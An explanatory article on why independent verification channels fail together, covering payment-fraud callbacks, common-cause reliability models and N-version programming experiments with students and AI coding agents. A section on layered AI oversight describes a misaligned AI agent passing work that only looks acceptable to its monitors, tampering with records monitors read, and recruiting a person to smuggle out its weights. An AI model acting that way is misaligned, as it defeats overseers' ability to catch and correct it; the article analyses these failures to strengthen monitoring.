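# Correlated failure of independent verification channels against a capable AI adversary

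## What does an out-of-band check assume?

An out-of-band check confirms a request by a different route from the one on which it arrived. Accounts departments use such checks for payments, websites for logins, and messaging apps for encryption keys. They all assume that someone who can forge a message on one route will have trouble forging the reply on another. With AI software, however, one person can imitate another in both writing and speech. Companies that build AI systems make a similar assumption when they rely on several overlapping checks to catch a system that misbehaves, hoping that the checks will not all miss the same thing.

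In a hypothetical case, an employee in a company's accounts department receives an email from the chief executive late on a Friday, asking for a transfer to a supplier's new bank account before the weekend. The employee confirms the request by phone, hears a familiar voice say yes, and sends the money.

The email and the phone call are two *channels*. A channel is any route by which somebody can check a claim, such as a sensor or an AI model that monitors another model. The employee is the *verifier*, the person or system that must decide whether a request or action is genuine and acceptable.

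The email and the phone call have *independent failure* if learning that the email is forged doesn't change the chance of a false answer on the phone. The call then adds a lot of protection, because the thief needs a second, unrelated piece of luck. In a *common-mode failure*, one cause makes several channels fail together. For example, a thief who has stolen the chief executive's phone, with the mailbox open on it, can both write the email and answer the call. The phone is then a *shared dependency*, meaning a device, account, supplier, dataset or person on which several channels rely. The company's risk depends on the *joint failure probability*, the probability that all the channels fail on the same request, which nobody can calculate from the reliability of each channel alone.

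Much of this vocabulary comes from engineering. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) glossary uses "common cause failure" when several things fail from one cause, and "common mode failure" when they also fail in the same manner. The distinction makes no difference to an employee about to send money, so the two terms can be treated as interchangeable here.

The glossary also defines *defence in depth*, the practice of placing several protections in series so that harm requires all of them to fail. The invented company might add a second signature and an alarm at the bank to its phone call. The IAEA uses the term in two senses. In reactor safety, it means consecutive and independent levels of protection that would all have to fail before anyone came to harm, and the agency calls the levels' independent effectiveness a "necessary element". In nuclear security, it means layers that somebody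 has to overcome or circumvent. The difference matters because designers hope a pump will fail for reasons unrelated to the next pump's weaknesses, whereas an intruder can study all the guards before choosing a way in.

### The assumption, stated exactly

The employee's phone call assumes that the adversary who controls the first channel is no more likely than anyone else to control the second.

This assumption requires only that succeeding with the email gives an attacker no advantage on the phone. It does not require phones to be secure, and allows for some being in thieves' hands at any moment.

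Cryptographers, who must state their assumptions before they can prove anything, usually also assume limits on what the adversary can do to the second channel. *The Ephemeral Pairing Problem* (Hoepman, 2008) studies how two devices with no shared secret can agree on an encryption key. In its model, the adversary may read, insert and change anything on the main network, but "by assumption" cannot insert or change messages on a second channel that carries only a few bits. *The Security of Lazy Users in Out-of-Band Authentication* (Naor, Rotem and Segev) describes the same arrangement in messaging apps. The adversary completely controls the main connection, but on the second channel it may read, delay or delete a message and cannot alter it undetected. In practice, the second channel is often two people who compare a code aloud and recognise each other's voices.

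None of this makes the second channel safe. *Trust a Few* (2026), an analysis of the weakest assumptions that a security protocol needs, treats an assumption about a channel as a restriction on what the adversary may do. A proof that relies on this restriction covers only adversaries who are bound by it. The office version of the assumption is weaker, since it allows for some chance failures on the phone, but it is harder to check. To know whether it holds, the company would have to know how the adversary got control of the email.

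### How the assumption fails

*Imitation* means sending a false message that appears to come from the real person, without controlling that person's devices or accounts. For example, the thief could write to the employee from a lookalike address in the chief executive's style, then call the employee and speak in the chief executive's voice.

Voice checks assume that nobody can synthesise Alice's voice well enough to fool Bob. In 1996, Philip Zimmermann warned in the manual for PGPfone, a program for encrypted calls, that an eavesdropper could sit between two callers and imitate each to the other. He called this a "daring attack" because the risk of detection was high. Van Gegel (2015) quotes the warning in *Pour one out for "voice authentication"*, a mailing-list discussion among security researchers. Bonneau (2015), who started the discussion, thought the defence was already lost, and expected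 synthesis to improve while human hearing stayed the same. There were reservations even then, since people may recognise an old colleague better than a stranger and not every attacker has the tools. Bonneau still refused to keep voice checks as an extra layer of defence, because they use up the very little attention users have to give.

In *channel compromise*, the adversary takes control of the device, account or network that carries the channel. *Business Email Compromise* (2024), a notice from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), describes criminals who take over legitimate mailboxes by tricking people or breaking into computers. Their emails come from the right address, and they can read old correspondence before writing. Similarly, if a thief persuades the phone company to move the chief executive's number to a new SIM card, a call to the correct number reaches the thief.

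The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), which set rules for logging in to online services, address both dangers. They tell verifiers to look for signs such as a recent SIM change before sending a code over the phone network. They forbid email as the second channel for a login, partly because a password alone may open the mailbox and partly because others can intercept or reroute the messages. They allow both channels to end on the same device, provided that the device does not leak information from one to the other without the user's participation. The check then depends entirely on the device meeting that condition.

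The adversary can also supply the second channel. A forged email from the chief executive can include a phone number that an accomplice answers when the employee calls to check, so the adversary doesn't need to compromise the executive's real phone. This is a common-mode failure because the same message supplies both the request and the means of confirming it. J.P. Morgan warns its customers against using phone numbers from emails and attached documents for this reason. It also warns them against looking up a bank's website through a search engine, because criminals plant false sites and search results.

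A check that starts on a secure channel can still end up relying on a compromised one. In a scenario J.P. Morgan describes, an employee phones a supplier's accounting department to confirm new payment details. The department emails the question to its finance chief, but a thief controls that mailbox and approves the change. The employee believes the confirmation came by phone, although the department got its answer by email.

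### Calls received and calls placed

A phone call's value as evidence depends first on who placed it. Someone who calls an employee chooses the moment and can falsify the number on the screen. The call is therefore a message from an unknown sender, who can make it convincing by imitation alone. Federal Reserve Financial Services' *From simple scams to sophisticated multichannel attacks*, a guide for banks, lists "verification" calls from falsified numbers among current fraud methods. According to J.P. Morgan, fraudsters who know that a company confirms payments by phone sometimes call first, so that the confirmation seems to have happened already.

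A *callback* is a call that the verifier places to a number known before the request arrived. Wells Fargo's *Tips to avoid business email compromise (BEC)* advises calling the sender on a "known, verified phone number" before acting. The phone network connects the call to whoever holds that number. If the thief can only imitate the chief executive, the real one picks up and the fraud fails. Supplying a different number doesn't help the thief either, because the employee does not dial it.

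A callback can still fail if an attacker controls the channel. A thief who has moved the chief executive's number to another SIM card will answer when the employee calls it. On a voice call, the thief must also sound like the chief executive, so the attack requires both control of the line and a good imitation. Better imitation therefore weakens the callback even when the employee follows the rules exactly.

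A check can also fail while both channels are sound, if it doesn't cover the detail the attacker changed. Suppose the chief executive really did order the transfer, and the thief changed only the account number in the email. An employee who calls to ask "did you want this paid?" will hear an honest yes. Similarly, Naor and colleagues showed that WhatsApp's protocol gave no protection against an attacker in the middle if users compared only half of the code on their screens. Different parts of the underlying message affected different parts of the code, so an attacker could change the parts that affected only the half nobody read.

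NIST no longer accepts a method in which users compare two codes and tap to approve, because users are too likely to tap without comparing. Its rules require the user to transfer the code from one channel to the other, which links the two channels. The equivalent for the payment is to have the chief executive read out the account number instead of just saying yes.

### Who the adversary is

So far the adversary has been a thief. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from advanced AI, distinguishes cases by which party has the bad intent. In *misuse*, a person instructs an AI system to cause harm against its developer's wishes. In *misalignment*, the AI system itself knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. The paper uses "knowingly" very broadly, to cover a bias instilled by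 training as well as a deliberate plan, so calling a system misaligned does not imply malice. It treats mistakes as a separate category. A system that overloads a power line because it lacks the maintenance records is dangerous, but it is not working against anyone, and ordinary testing does much more to prevent such accidents than to prevent misuse or misalignment.

A *capable AI adversary* can be a person who uses AI to deceive a verifier or an AI system that acts against its own overseers. "Capable" here means competent on more than one channel. Checking an email by phone worked against a forger who could write excellent emails but could not mimic a voice. The two kinds of adversary can also work together. Shah and colleagues mention an AI system that recruits a malicious person to help smuggle out its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

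### An AI system under several monitors

Suppose the same company lets an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks by itself, maintain its payment software. The agent proposes a change to the code. One monitoring model reads the change, another reads the agent's written reasoning, and an engineer reviews both monitors' reports before deciding whether to approve the change. The proposed change corresponds to the email, each monitor is a channel, and the engineer is the verifier. A harmful change gets through only if every check misses it.

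*Layered oversight* means applying defence in depth to an AI system through training, testing, monitoring, human review and outside audit. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that AI developers are adopting this strategy because every safeguard has limitations. It compares the safeguards to stacked slices of Swiss cheese, where a hazard passes through only if the holes in every slice line up.

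Two checks can fail together, as when a thief who has someone's email also has their phone. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider the same problem for the techniques developers use to make AI systems safe. They point out that if all the techniques failed under exactly the same conditions, combining them would add no protection. They conclude that researchers should often prefer a less reliable technique that fails in different circumstances to a more reliable one that fails alongside the rest.

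The ways of defeating a payment check have counterparts in AI monitoring. The counterpart of a mimicked voice is work that only looks acceptable to each monitor. Shah and colleagues give the example of a system whose confident answers stand up to human scrutiny, although it has learned enough to know that they are wrong. Compromising a channel would mean controlling a monitor's computer or the records that the monitor reads. To guard against this, they borrow from computer security and treat the AI system as an "untrusted insider", with limits on what it can access. An engineer who judges an agent's work by a test or summary that the agent wrote is like someone who checks a payment request by calling the phone number in the email.

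A callback works because one person, the chief executive, knows whether the request is genuine, and a sound channel to that person settles the matter. The AI case is harder in this respect because there may be nobody who already knows whether the agent's code is safe. Each monitor has to form a judgement, and two monitors can make the same mistake even if no one has tampered with either, for instance because one company trained both on the same data. Shah and colleagues expect supervision to become more difficult as AI systems become more capable than their supervisors, and they plan to use AI for part of the oversight. That makes shared dependencies of this kind hard to avoid.

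*Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of safeguards for AI systems that predict how their surroundings will change, recommends "partially independent observations, models, and authority" so that one corrupted part cannot defeat every layer. In the invented company, this would mean that a second person judges information from a source other than the email and can stop the transfer without the employee's consent.

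## How much protection is lost when channels fail together?

Suppose that the invented company's email system makes one fraudulent request in a hundred look genuine, and that the phone call wrongly confirms one in a hundred, so each channel has a failure probability of 0.01. If the failures are independent, the joint failure probability is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 by the *product rule*, which means one fraud in ten thousand gets past both channels. A third independent channel of the same quality would reduce this to one in a million.

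The product rule makes safety look easy to achieve, since it implies that several mediocre channels add up to one excellent system. In lecture slides on dependent failures, Zio (2025) asks how many parallel parts an engineer must install to push a system's failure probability below 10⁻¹⁰. Each part fails with probability 0.2, and the system works as long as one of them does. The product rule gives fifteen parts, with a combined failure probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹¹. But all fifteen draw on one power supply, which fails with probability 10⁻⁵, so the system's true failure probability is about 10⁻⁵, some 300,000 times the calculated value. The last seven parts contribute almost nothing, because eight would already be more reliable than the supply.

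### The covariance term

A formula that holds for any two channels, independent or not, has one more term:

P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails) + Cov(A, B)

The *covariance*, Cov(A, B), is the true probability that both channels fail minus the product of their separate failure probabilities. It is zero when the failures are independent, positive when the channels fail together more often than they would by chance, and negative when one channel tends to work where the other fails. Rausand and Lundteigen's teaching slides, *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, call the last two cases positive and negative dependence. Common-cause failures are a form of positive dependence.

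If two channels each fail with probability 0.01, the probability that both fail on the same request ranges from 0 to 0.01. It is 0 if they never fail together and 0.01 if they always do, in which case the phone call adds no protection beyond the email.

When failures are rare, even a small correlation between two channels greatly raises the probability that both fail. Correlation is covariance rescaled so that 1 means the channels always fail together. If each channel fails 1% of the time, a correlation of 0.1 makes the probability of joint failure 0.00109, about eleven times the 0.0001 expected if they failed independently.

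Reliability engineers have two main explanations for the covariance, whose source the formula doesn't give. One is that a single event disables several channels. The other is that some requests are hard for all the channels, even though nothing connects them.

### One event that disables several channels

K. N. Fleming introduced the *beta-factor model* in 1975, and Rausand and Lundteigen think it may still be the most common approach across industries. It splits each channel's failures into two parts. A fraction β comes from causes that hit every channel at once, and the remaining 1 − β comes from causes that hit that channel alone. If each channel fails with probability p, two channels fail together when the common cause strikes or when both happen to fail separately:

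P(both fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With p = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the common cause contributes 0.001 and separate failures that happen to coincide contribute 0.009², or 0.000081. The total is about 0.00108. The phone call therefore cuts the risk by a factor of about nine, rather than the factor of a hundred given by the product rule.

A third channel changes only the small term, which drops from 0.009² to 0.009³, so the total falls from 0.00108 to 0.00100. Further channels cannot bring the total below βp = 0.001, so the company can reduce the risk it would face with one channel by at most a factor of 1/β, which is ten here.

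Rausand and Lundteigen divide each shared cause behind β into a *root cause* and a *coupling factor*, the common property that exposes several components to it. Their examples of coupling factors include the same design, software, staff, procedures and location. When a thief steals the chief executive's phone, the theft is the root cause, and the coupling factor is that the mailbox and the phone line are on one device.

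A company can reduce either β or each channel's chance of failing. If moving the mailbox to another device halves β, the joint probability falls to about 0.00059. If every channel becomes half as likely to fail and β stays the same, it falls to about 0.00052. Either change reduces the joint probability far more than adding the third channel does.

β is hard to estimate. Engineers use failure records where they have them, and otherwise expert judgement or a checklist. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety electronics, has a checklist of 37 questions on matters such as physical separation, diversity and staff training. The answers give a β between 0.5% and 5% for the computers that make the safety decision, and between 1% and 10% for sensors and for the devices that act on the decision. Rausand and Lundteigen report complaints that many of the questions are ambiguous, that the scores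 seem rather arbitrary, and that an improvement on one or two questions may leave β unchanged. The ranges also come from industrial equipment, so a company can't use them to determine β for an email and a phone call.

For software, β can be much higher. Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method*, study digital control systems in nuclear plants. Redundant controllers in these systems often run identical code, so the same operating conditions can trigger the same defect in all of them. They therefore adapted an older hardware checklist, whose scores ran from 0.001 to 0.3, so that β could go as high as 0.999. At that value, a second controller adds almost no protection against software faults.

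### When a cause disables some channels and spares others

The beta-factor model assumes that a shared cause disables every channel in the group, which makes a third channel look almost useless. But a shared cause can disable some channels and leave others working. For example, a thief who has the chief executive's phone may still have no control over the bank's alarm.

The *alpha-factor model*, which Mosleh and Siu proposed in 1987, also accounts for how many channels fail together. O'Connor and Mosleh's *Extending the Alpha Factor Model for Cause Based Treatment* defines α_k as the probability that a failure, once it happens, disables k of the m components in a group. Analysts estimate α_k from failure records by dividing the number of events that disabled k components by the total number of failure events.

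Suppose three channels each fail with probability 0.01. As before, 90% of a channel's failures affect it alone, but now 7% affect one other channel too and 3% affect all three. A cause that disables all three has probability 0.03 × 0.01 = 0.0003. A cause that disables only one particular pair has probability 0.07 × 0.01 ÷ 2 = 0.00035, because each channel has two possible partners.

With chance coincidences included, two channels fail together with probability about 0.00074 and three with probability about 0.00031, so the third channel more than halves the risk. Under the beta-factor model, with the same 10% of failures shared, it reduces the risk by about 7%.

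Both are *ratio models*, which apply a ratio observed in one set of equipment to another. O'Connor and Mosleh note that the ratio may not transfer, that the models treat all the components in a group as alike, and that an analyst who knows why a component failed cannot use that knowledge.

Their own variant gives each coupling factor its own numbers. In their worked example, two pumps share a maintenance team and a room, while another pair shares only an installation procedure. With the failure counts they assume, about 3.9% of a pump's failures spread through the shared team and room, and 0.1% through the shared procedure. Shorthill and colleagues use a simpler version, in which a component can belong to several groups, each with its own β. *Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method* (Wishart, Kiper and Beckton, 2026) assesses another method that builds the causes of failure into the numbers.

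For a payment check, the company would find it useful to list what each pair of channels has in common, rather than rely on a single figure for the whole system.

### Requests that are hard for every channel

Channels that share no device, supplier or staff can still fail together, because some requests are harder to judge than others. If a forged invoice arrives in the week when the chief executive really is negotiating with the supplier named on it, the email looks plausible, and a colleague who answers the phone may sincerely say that the payment sounds right.

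*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed that having separate teams write versions of a program to the same specification is not enough to make the versions fail independently. Engineers had hoped that it would be, and that a vote among the versions would therefore be extremely reliable.

Let θ(x) be the probability that a channel fails on case x. If the channel is a program, θ(x) is the proportion of all the programs teams might have written that would fail on input x.

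On a given case x, two similar channels produced separately each fail with probability θ(x). Their failures on that case are independent, so the probability that both fail is θ(x)².

E denotes the average over all the cases that arrive, weighted by how often each occurs. Across these cases, a single channel fails with probability E[θ], and both channels fail with probability E[θ²].

Finally, use the definition of variance, the standard measure of how much a quantity varies. Var(θ) equals E[θ²] − (E[θ])², and so:

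P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term is the product rule and the second is the covariance. For similar channels the covariance is a variance, which cannot be negative, so on average they never do better than independent channels, and they do as well only if every case is equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee thought such uniform difficulty unlikely in most applications. They also warned against treating a low failure rate as a sign of independence, because only the variation in difficulty matters.

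For example, suppose 90% of fraudulent requests are easy, with θ = 0.001, and 10% are hard, with θ = 0.091. The average is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.091 = 0.01, so each channel on its own performs as well as before. But E[θ²] is 0.9 × 0.001² + 0.1 × 0.091², or about 0.00083, which is more than eight times the 0.0001 that the product rule gives.

This happens because a failure is evidence that the request is hard. Before the email is checked, a request has a 10% chance of being hard. Once the email has fooled the employee, that chance rises to 91%, because nearly all failures happen on hard requests. The phone call then fails with a probability of about 0.083, compared with an average of 0.01 over all requests.

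More protection is lost when failures are concentrated in fewer cases. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives a small invented example in which programs never fail on 99% of demands and often fail on the rest. A single program fails with probability 0.0058. The product rule predicts that both programs in a pair will fail with probability 0.000034. The true figure is 0.0037, about 110 times higher, so adding the second program removes only about a third of the risk.

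A third channel can still be worth having under this model. With the easy and hard requests above, three channels fail together with probability E[θ³], about 0.000075, which is one eleventh of the probability for two. The third channel helps because even a hard request fools each channel only one time in eleven. The beta-factor model gave almost no improvement because it corresponds roughly to a case where 0.1% of requests always fool every channel, however many are added, and the others are all equally hard.

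Nobody knows θ(x) for a new system, because estimating it would require testing many separately built channels on the same case. The averages also depend on how often each kind of request arrives, which an adversary can influence.

### Channels with different weaknesses

Eckhardt and Lee's result applies to channels of the same kind, which find the same cases hard. A company can also choose channels that differ on purpose. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, a 1989 paper, extended the model to programs that teams develop by different methods. In what is now called the Littlewood–Miller model, each method has its own difficulty function:

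P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The variance is now a covariance, which can be negative. If the requests that are hard for channel A tend to be easy for channel B, the two fail together less often than independent channels would.

With the same numbers as before, 10% of requests are hard for each channel, and each channel fails on 1% of all requests. The probability that both fail on the same request depends on how much their sets of hard requests overlap.

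| Share of A's hard requests that are also hard for B | Probability that both fail |
|---|---|
| All | 0.00083 |
| Half | 0.00042 |
| One in ten | 0.00010 |
| None | 0.00002 |

Chance would produce an overlap of one in ten, which gives the same answer as the product rule. With no overlap, the pair is five times better than the product rule predicts.

In 2001, Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming negative covariance for a real system, and suggested that it might be little more than a mathematical curiosity. They were more positive about deliberately using different methods. Two methods will nearly always differ somewhat in which requests are hard for them, and if the methods are equally good on average, even a partial difference beats using one method twice. Even if they share half of their hard requests, the joint failure probability is half what it would be with one method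 used twice. Similarly, if five channels are built by three equally good methods and any one channel can prevent the harm, an even spread such as AABBC is better than AAABC.

The condition that the methods be equally good matters because, as Littlewood and colleagues point out, a very different second channel can still be a bad choice if it is much less reliable. The second channel's value depends on how it does on the requests that defeat the first. A second copy of channel A fails on 9.1% of A's hard requests. If B fails on 12% of them, the company would do better with two copies of A, however different B's other weaknesses are from A's.

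The reverse also happens. Suppose that B fails on 5% of all requests, five times A's average rate, but on only 1% of the requests that A finds hard. The probability that A and B both fail is then about 0.00014, against 0.00083 for two copies of A. Dung and Mai advise preferring a less reliable safety technique that fails in different circumstances, which is sound only when, as here, the combination is less likely to fail than two copies of the more reliable technique.

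All these results are averages over the channels somebody might have built. A particular pair can be much better or worse, so a company that has chosen its two channels still has to measure how often they fail together.

### Which channels have to agree?

In the cases so far, a fraud succeeded only if every channel failed, because every channel had to confirm the payment. Littlewood and colleagues analyse the same arrangement in a nuclear plant, where either of two protection channels can order a shutdown. An accident therefore requires both to miss the danger. When every channel must confirm, any one can refuse the payment, so an extra channel can only lower the risk of fraud, though perhaps by very little.

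Account recovery, by contrast, often requires only one channel. A website may let a user who has lost a password back in through an email link, a text message or a call to the help desk, so an attacker needs only one of them to fail. If three independent channels each fail with probability 0.01, the probability that at least one fails is 1 − 0.99³, or about 0.03. Each added channel makes the account less safe, and the overall failure probability is never lower than that of the weakest channel.

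Dependence lowers the risk under this rule. If the three recovery channels always failed together, the risk would be 0.01 instead of 0.03. A common cause of failure raises the risk when a design relies on one channel to catch what another misses, and account recovery doesn't rely on that.

Majority voting lies between the two rules. If three independent channels each fail with probability 0.01, the probability that two or more fail is about 0.0003. Adding a common cause with β = 0.1 raises this to 0.00124, close to the 0.00108 for two channels that must both confirm. Rausand and Lundteigen explain that the figures are close because the common cause in the beta-factor model disables all the channels, so the common-cause term is the same under either voting rule.

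Eckhardt and Lee also examined majority votes among larger numbers of programs. In one of their hypothetical examples, a single program fails with probability 0.0002. If programs failed independently, a vote among five would reduce this probability by more than five orders of magnitude. When some inputs are harder than others, the reduction is only about two orders of magnitude, and getting the failure probability below 10⁻⁹ takes seventeen programs instead of five.

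Adding voters can even make a system worse. If a request fools 60% of the channels that a company might use, one channel gets it wrong with probability 0.6 and a majority of three with probability 0.65, rising towards 1 as the company adds voters. In another of Eckhardt and Lee's cases, the system works best with seven programs and gets worse with more. Deliberately using different methods does not always solve this problem. Littlewood and colleagues note that, under a two-out-of-three vote, three different methods can do worse than one method used three times.

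### The cost in false alarms

Requiring every channel to confirm gives the most protection against fraud, but it also holds up more genuine payments, because any one channel can wrongly refuse, for instance when the chief executive doesn't answer the phone. Suppose each channel wrongly refuses 2% of genuine requests, independently of the others, and fraud follows the beta-factor model with p = 0.01 and β = 0.1. A large payment office that receives 1,000 fraudulent requests and 100,000 genuine ones could then expect the following.

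| Rule | Frauds paid | Genuine payments held up |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 10 | 2,000 |
| Two channels, both must confirm | 1.1 | 3,960 |
| Three channels, all must confirm | 1.0 | 5,881 |
| Three channels, two must confirm | 1.2 | 118 |
| Three channels, any one suffices | 28 | 1 |

If every channel must confirm a payment, adding a third channel holds up another 1,900 genuine payments and prevents less than a tenth of one fraud. Even with two channels, about four out of five refusals are false alarms, which gives busy employees a reason to override them.

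The majority rule looks best by a wide margin. It allows slightly more fraud than requiring unanimity among the same three channels, but holds up about a fiftieth as many genuine payments. This result depends on β. When a common cause accounts for most of the successful frauds, those frauds get past both rules, so requiring unanimity prevents few additional ones. If the channels failed independently, unanimity would let through 0.001 frauds and the majority rule 0.3.

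It also depends on the false refusals being independent, and they may well not be. A chief executive on a long flight can neither take the call nor approve the payment in an app. If a tenth of the false refusals came from causes like this, which block every channel at once, the majority rule would hold up about 300 genuine payments instead of 118.

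## Do channels built separately fail separately?

Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts that programs from separate teams will fail together whenever some inputs are harder than others. The size of the effect has to be measured, and this is easiest with software, because a researcher can run dozens of programs on the same million inputs and record every failure. That would be hard to do with emails and phone calls.

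### Twenty-seven programs for one task

By the mid-1980s, engineers were using pairs of separately written programs to control the wing flaps of the Airbus A310 and railway signals around Gothenburg. This is *N-version programming*, the technique that Eckhardt and Lee had analysed. Some supporters thought that programs used this way would each need less testing.

Knight and Leveson tested the assumption behind this confidence in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They asked 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, to each write a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. The decision depends on fifteen conditions, most of them geometric, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius. Knight and Leveson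 had rewritten the specification after an earlier experiment exposed ambiguities in it.

The students were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Each program got a different set of tests, so that a shared set would not remove the same faults from all of them.

Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million random cases. They compared each program's 241 outputs for each case with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests, and counted any difference as a failure. The programs were reliable. Six never failed, the worst failed on just under 1% of cases, and the average failure rate was about 0.07%.

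But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs failed independently, their individual failure rates would imply only about 127 cases with two or more failures.

Students at different universities also wrote programs that failed on the same cases. One Virginia program failed on 323 of the million cases, and an Irvine program failed on all 323 of those and 613 others. If the two programs had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would have been less than one.

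### How the test of independence works

The test starts from each program's own failure rate, p₁ to p₂₇, and asks how often two or more would fail on the same case if nothing linked them. The probability that no program fails is

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇)

The probability P₁ that exactly one program fails is the sum, over all 27 programs, of the chance that a given program fails and the other 26 don't. The probability that two or more fail is therefore 1 − P₀ − P₁. Multiplying this by a million cases gives the expected count of about 127.

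The actual count would vary a little by luck, with a standard deviation of about 11. The *z-statistic* measures how many standard deviations separate the observed count from the expected one:

z = (observed − expected) / standard deviation

Knight and Leveson had set the threshold for rejecting independence at the 99% confidence level, which requires a z above 2.33, or roughly 153 coincident cases. They found 1,255 cases, which gave a z of 100.51.

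This calculation assumes that a program is equally likely to fail on every input, so a high z doesn't mean that anyone copied. Students working entirely alone would also produce a high z if some inputs were hard for most of them. The students' own accounts support this explanation, because they gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts of the task had given them the most trouble.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not after a computer has rounded the numbers. Others, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, remembered that the angle between them could be 0 degrees but forgot 180. This omission made one program fail 231 times and another only 37 times, and the first failed on every case where the second did.

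Two programs can also fail together without containing the same mistake. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* describes coincident failures that came from faults in seemingly unrelated parts of the code. The same input sent both programs into calculations that their programmers had got wrong in different ways. Searching two channels for identical flaws will therefore miss some of the dependence between them.

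Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students argued that Knight and Leveson's experiment had used a casual development process and too little testing, and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson replied that their programs failed less often than those in the critics' own experiments for which failure rates had been published. They also pointed out that the critics had counted identical faults instead of testing whether failures coincided.

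A follow-up led by David Eckhardt of NASA, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, provided better evidence. It used 20 programs from four universities and a development method close to the one the critics recommended, and one of the critics took part. The failures were again not independent. This largely answers the complaint about method, but not the objection that the programs were small and all written by students.

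### The same task, given to AI coding agents

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus gave the original specification to AI agents that write and test code (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). They combined 23 models with five agent tools, such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and asked for each program in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the same kind of 200-case screening and were then tested on a million random cases.

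At least two programs failed together on 429 cases, compared with the 115.36 expected if failures were independent. The z-statistic was 29.2, which rejects independence here as well. The observed count was 3.7 times the expected count, against about ten times in 1986, but the other results don't support the conclusion that AI agents are more independent of one another than students were. Of the 48 programs, 21 failed at least once, and in 121 of the 210 pairs they form, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

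The ratio looks low mainly because one program failed 10,469 times. A program that fails so often will sometimes fail alongside others by chance, which raises the expected number of shared failures. Within each programming language, where there are fewer chance coincidences, the ratio ranged from 17 to 155.

Changing the language or the agent tool did little to separate the failures. There were 419 coincident cases within each language (Python, Rust and Pascal) and only 429 in total, so nearly all of them must be the same cases. Of the pairs of programs that could be compared, 65% had identical failures when both came from the same agent tool, and 55% when they came from different tools.

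Ron and colleagues traced most of the failures to two of the fifteen conditions, both of which test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points. For a long, flat triangle, that circle is much larger than the smallest one that contains the points, so the program rejects points that do fit.

A smaller group of failures came from an ambiguity in the specification, which doesn't say which of two angles to compare with a threshold. Rounding makes the choice matter in borderline cases. The researchers attribute most errors to weaknesses in the specification, which seems too generous to the agents. The circle mistake is bad geometry, and clearer wording would help only by warning against it. The distinction matters when trying to separate two channels, because rewriting an ambiguous instruction can remove a common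 cause of failure, but a hard problem will still be hard for the next channel.

The researchers also formed every possible group of three from the 48 programs and took a majority vote in each. The average number of failures fell from 387.44 for a single program to 130.99 for a group of three, and 11,844 of the 17,296 groups never failed. They regard this as strong evidence that the technique is useful in practice.

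It is useful, but the count of faultless groups overstates its benefit. Twenty-seven of the programs never failed on their own, and two of them in the same group can't be outvoted. Such groups make up 10,296 of the 11,844 faultless groups. Much of the fall in the average also comes from the one very bad program, which produced more than half of all the individual failures. Without it, the average for a single program would have been about 173.

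Removing the effect of one bad program is still useful, since a buyer doesn't know in advance which program is bad. The worst group of three failed 419 times, while the worst single program failed 10,469 times. But voting could not help with the circle problem when two members of a group shared the mistake.

In this experiment, a single Codex program that passed the screening would have been simpler to use than a group of three and would have beaten the average group, because none of those Codex programs failed afterwards. Nobody could have relied on this beforehand, and it may not hold for another task. The experiment covers one specification, and each combination of tool, model and language produced only one program.

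### Common causes in nuclear plants

Physical equipment should fail more independently than software. Pumps wear out, and one pump's bearings can fail without affecting another's. A design mistake, on the other hand, is present from the start in everything that shares the design.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), with Idaho National Laboratory, maintains a database of common-cause failures that have occurred in commercial reactors since 1980. Analysts search plant failure reports for events that meet four conditions. *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2022) lists them. First, at least two components in the same system must fail or deteriorate. Second, they must do so close enough in time to put the system's ability to do its task in doubt. Third, a single cause and a coupling factor must link them. Fourth, the cause can't be the failure of equipment outside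 those components.

A shared property can be a coupling factor for one cause of failure and not another. If two pumps are in the same room, the room is a coupling factor for flooding but not for a worn bearing in one pump. A shared maintenance crew would be a coupling factor if it fitted the wrong bearing to both.

Many events are less clear than this, so the analysts use fractions. If three components have deteriorated without failing outright, the analysts might record 0.81 of an event that disabled one component, 0.18 of an event that disabled two and 0.01 of an event that disabled all three. Ma, Atwood and Schroeder (2021) write in *Developing Generic Prior Distributions for Common Cause Failure Alpha Factors* that each event is reviewed by two analysts, then by a risk specialist and then by outside experts, but they acknowledge that analysts can still read the same report differently.

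For equipment in general, the data from 1997 to 2015 show that about 2% of failure events in a pair of components disable both. In a group of three, about 1.4% disable two and 0.5% disable all three.

These percentages are shares of failure events, so they need converting before they can be compared with the β of the beta-factor model. Out of 100 failure events in a pair of components, 98 disable only one component, or 49 each, and two disable both. Each component therefore fails 51 times, and two of those failures, or about 4%, are shared. With a β of 0.04, adding a second component can reduce the risk by a factor of about 25 at most.

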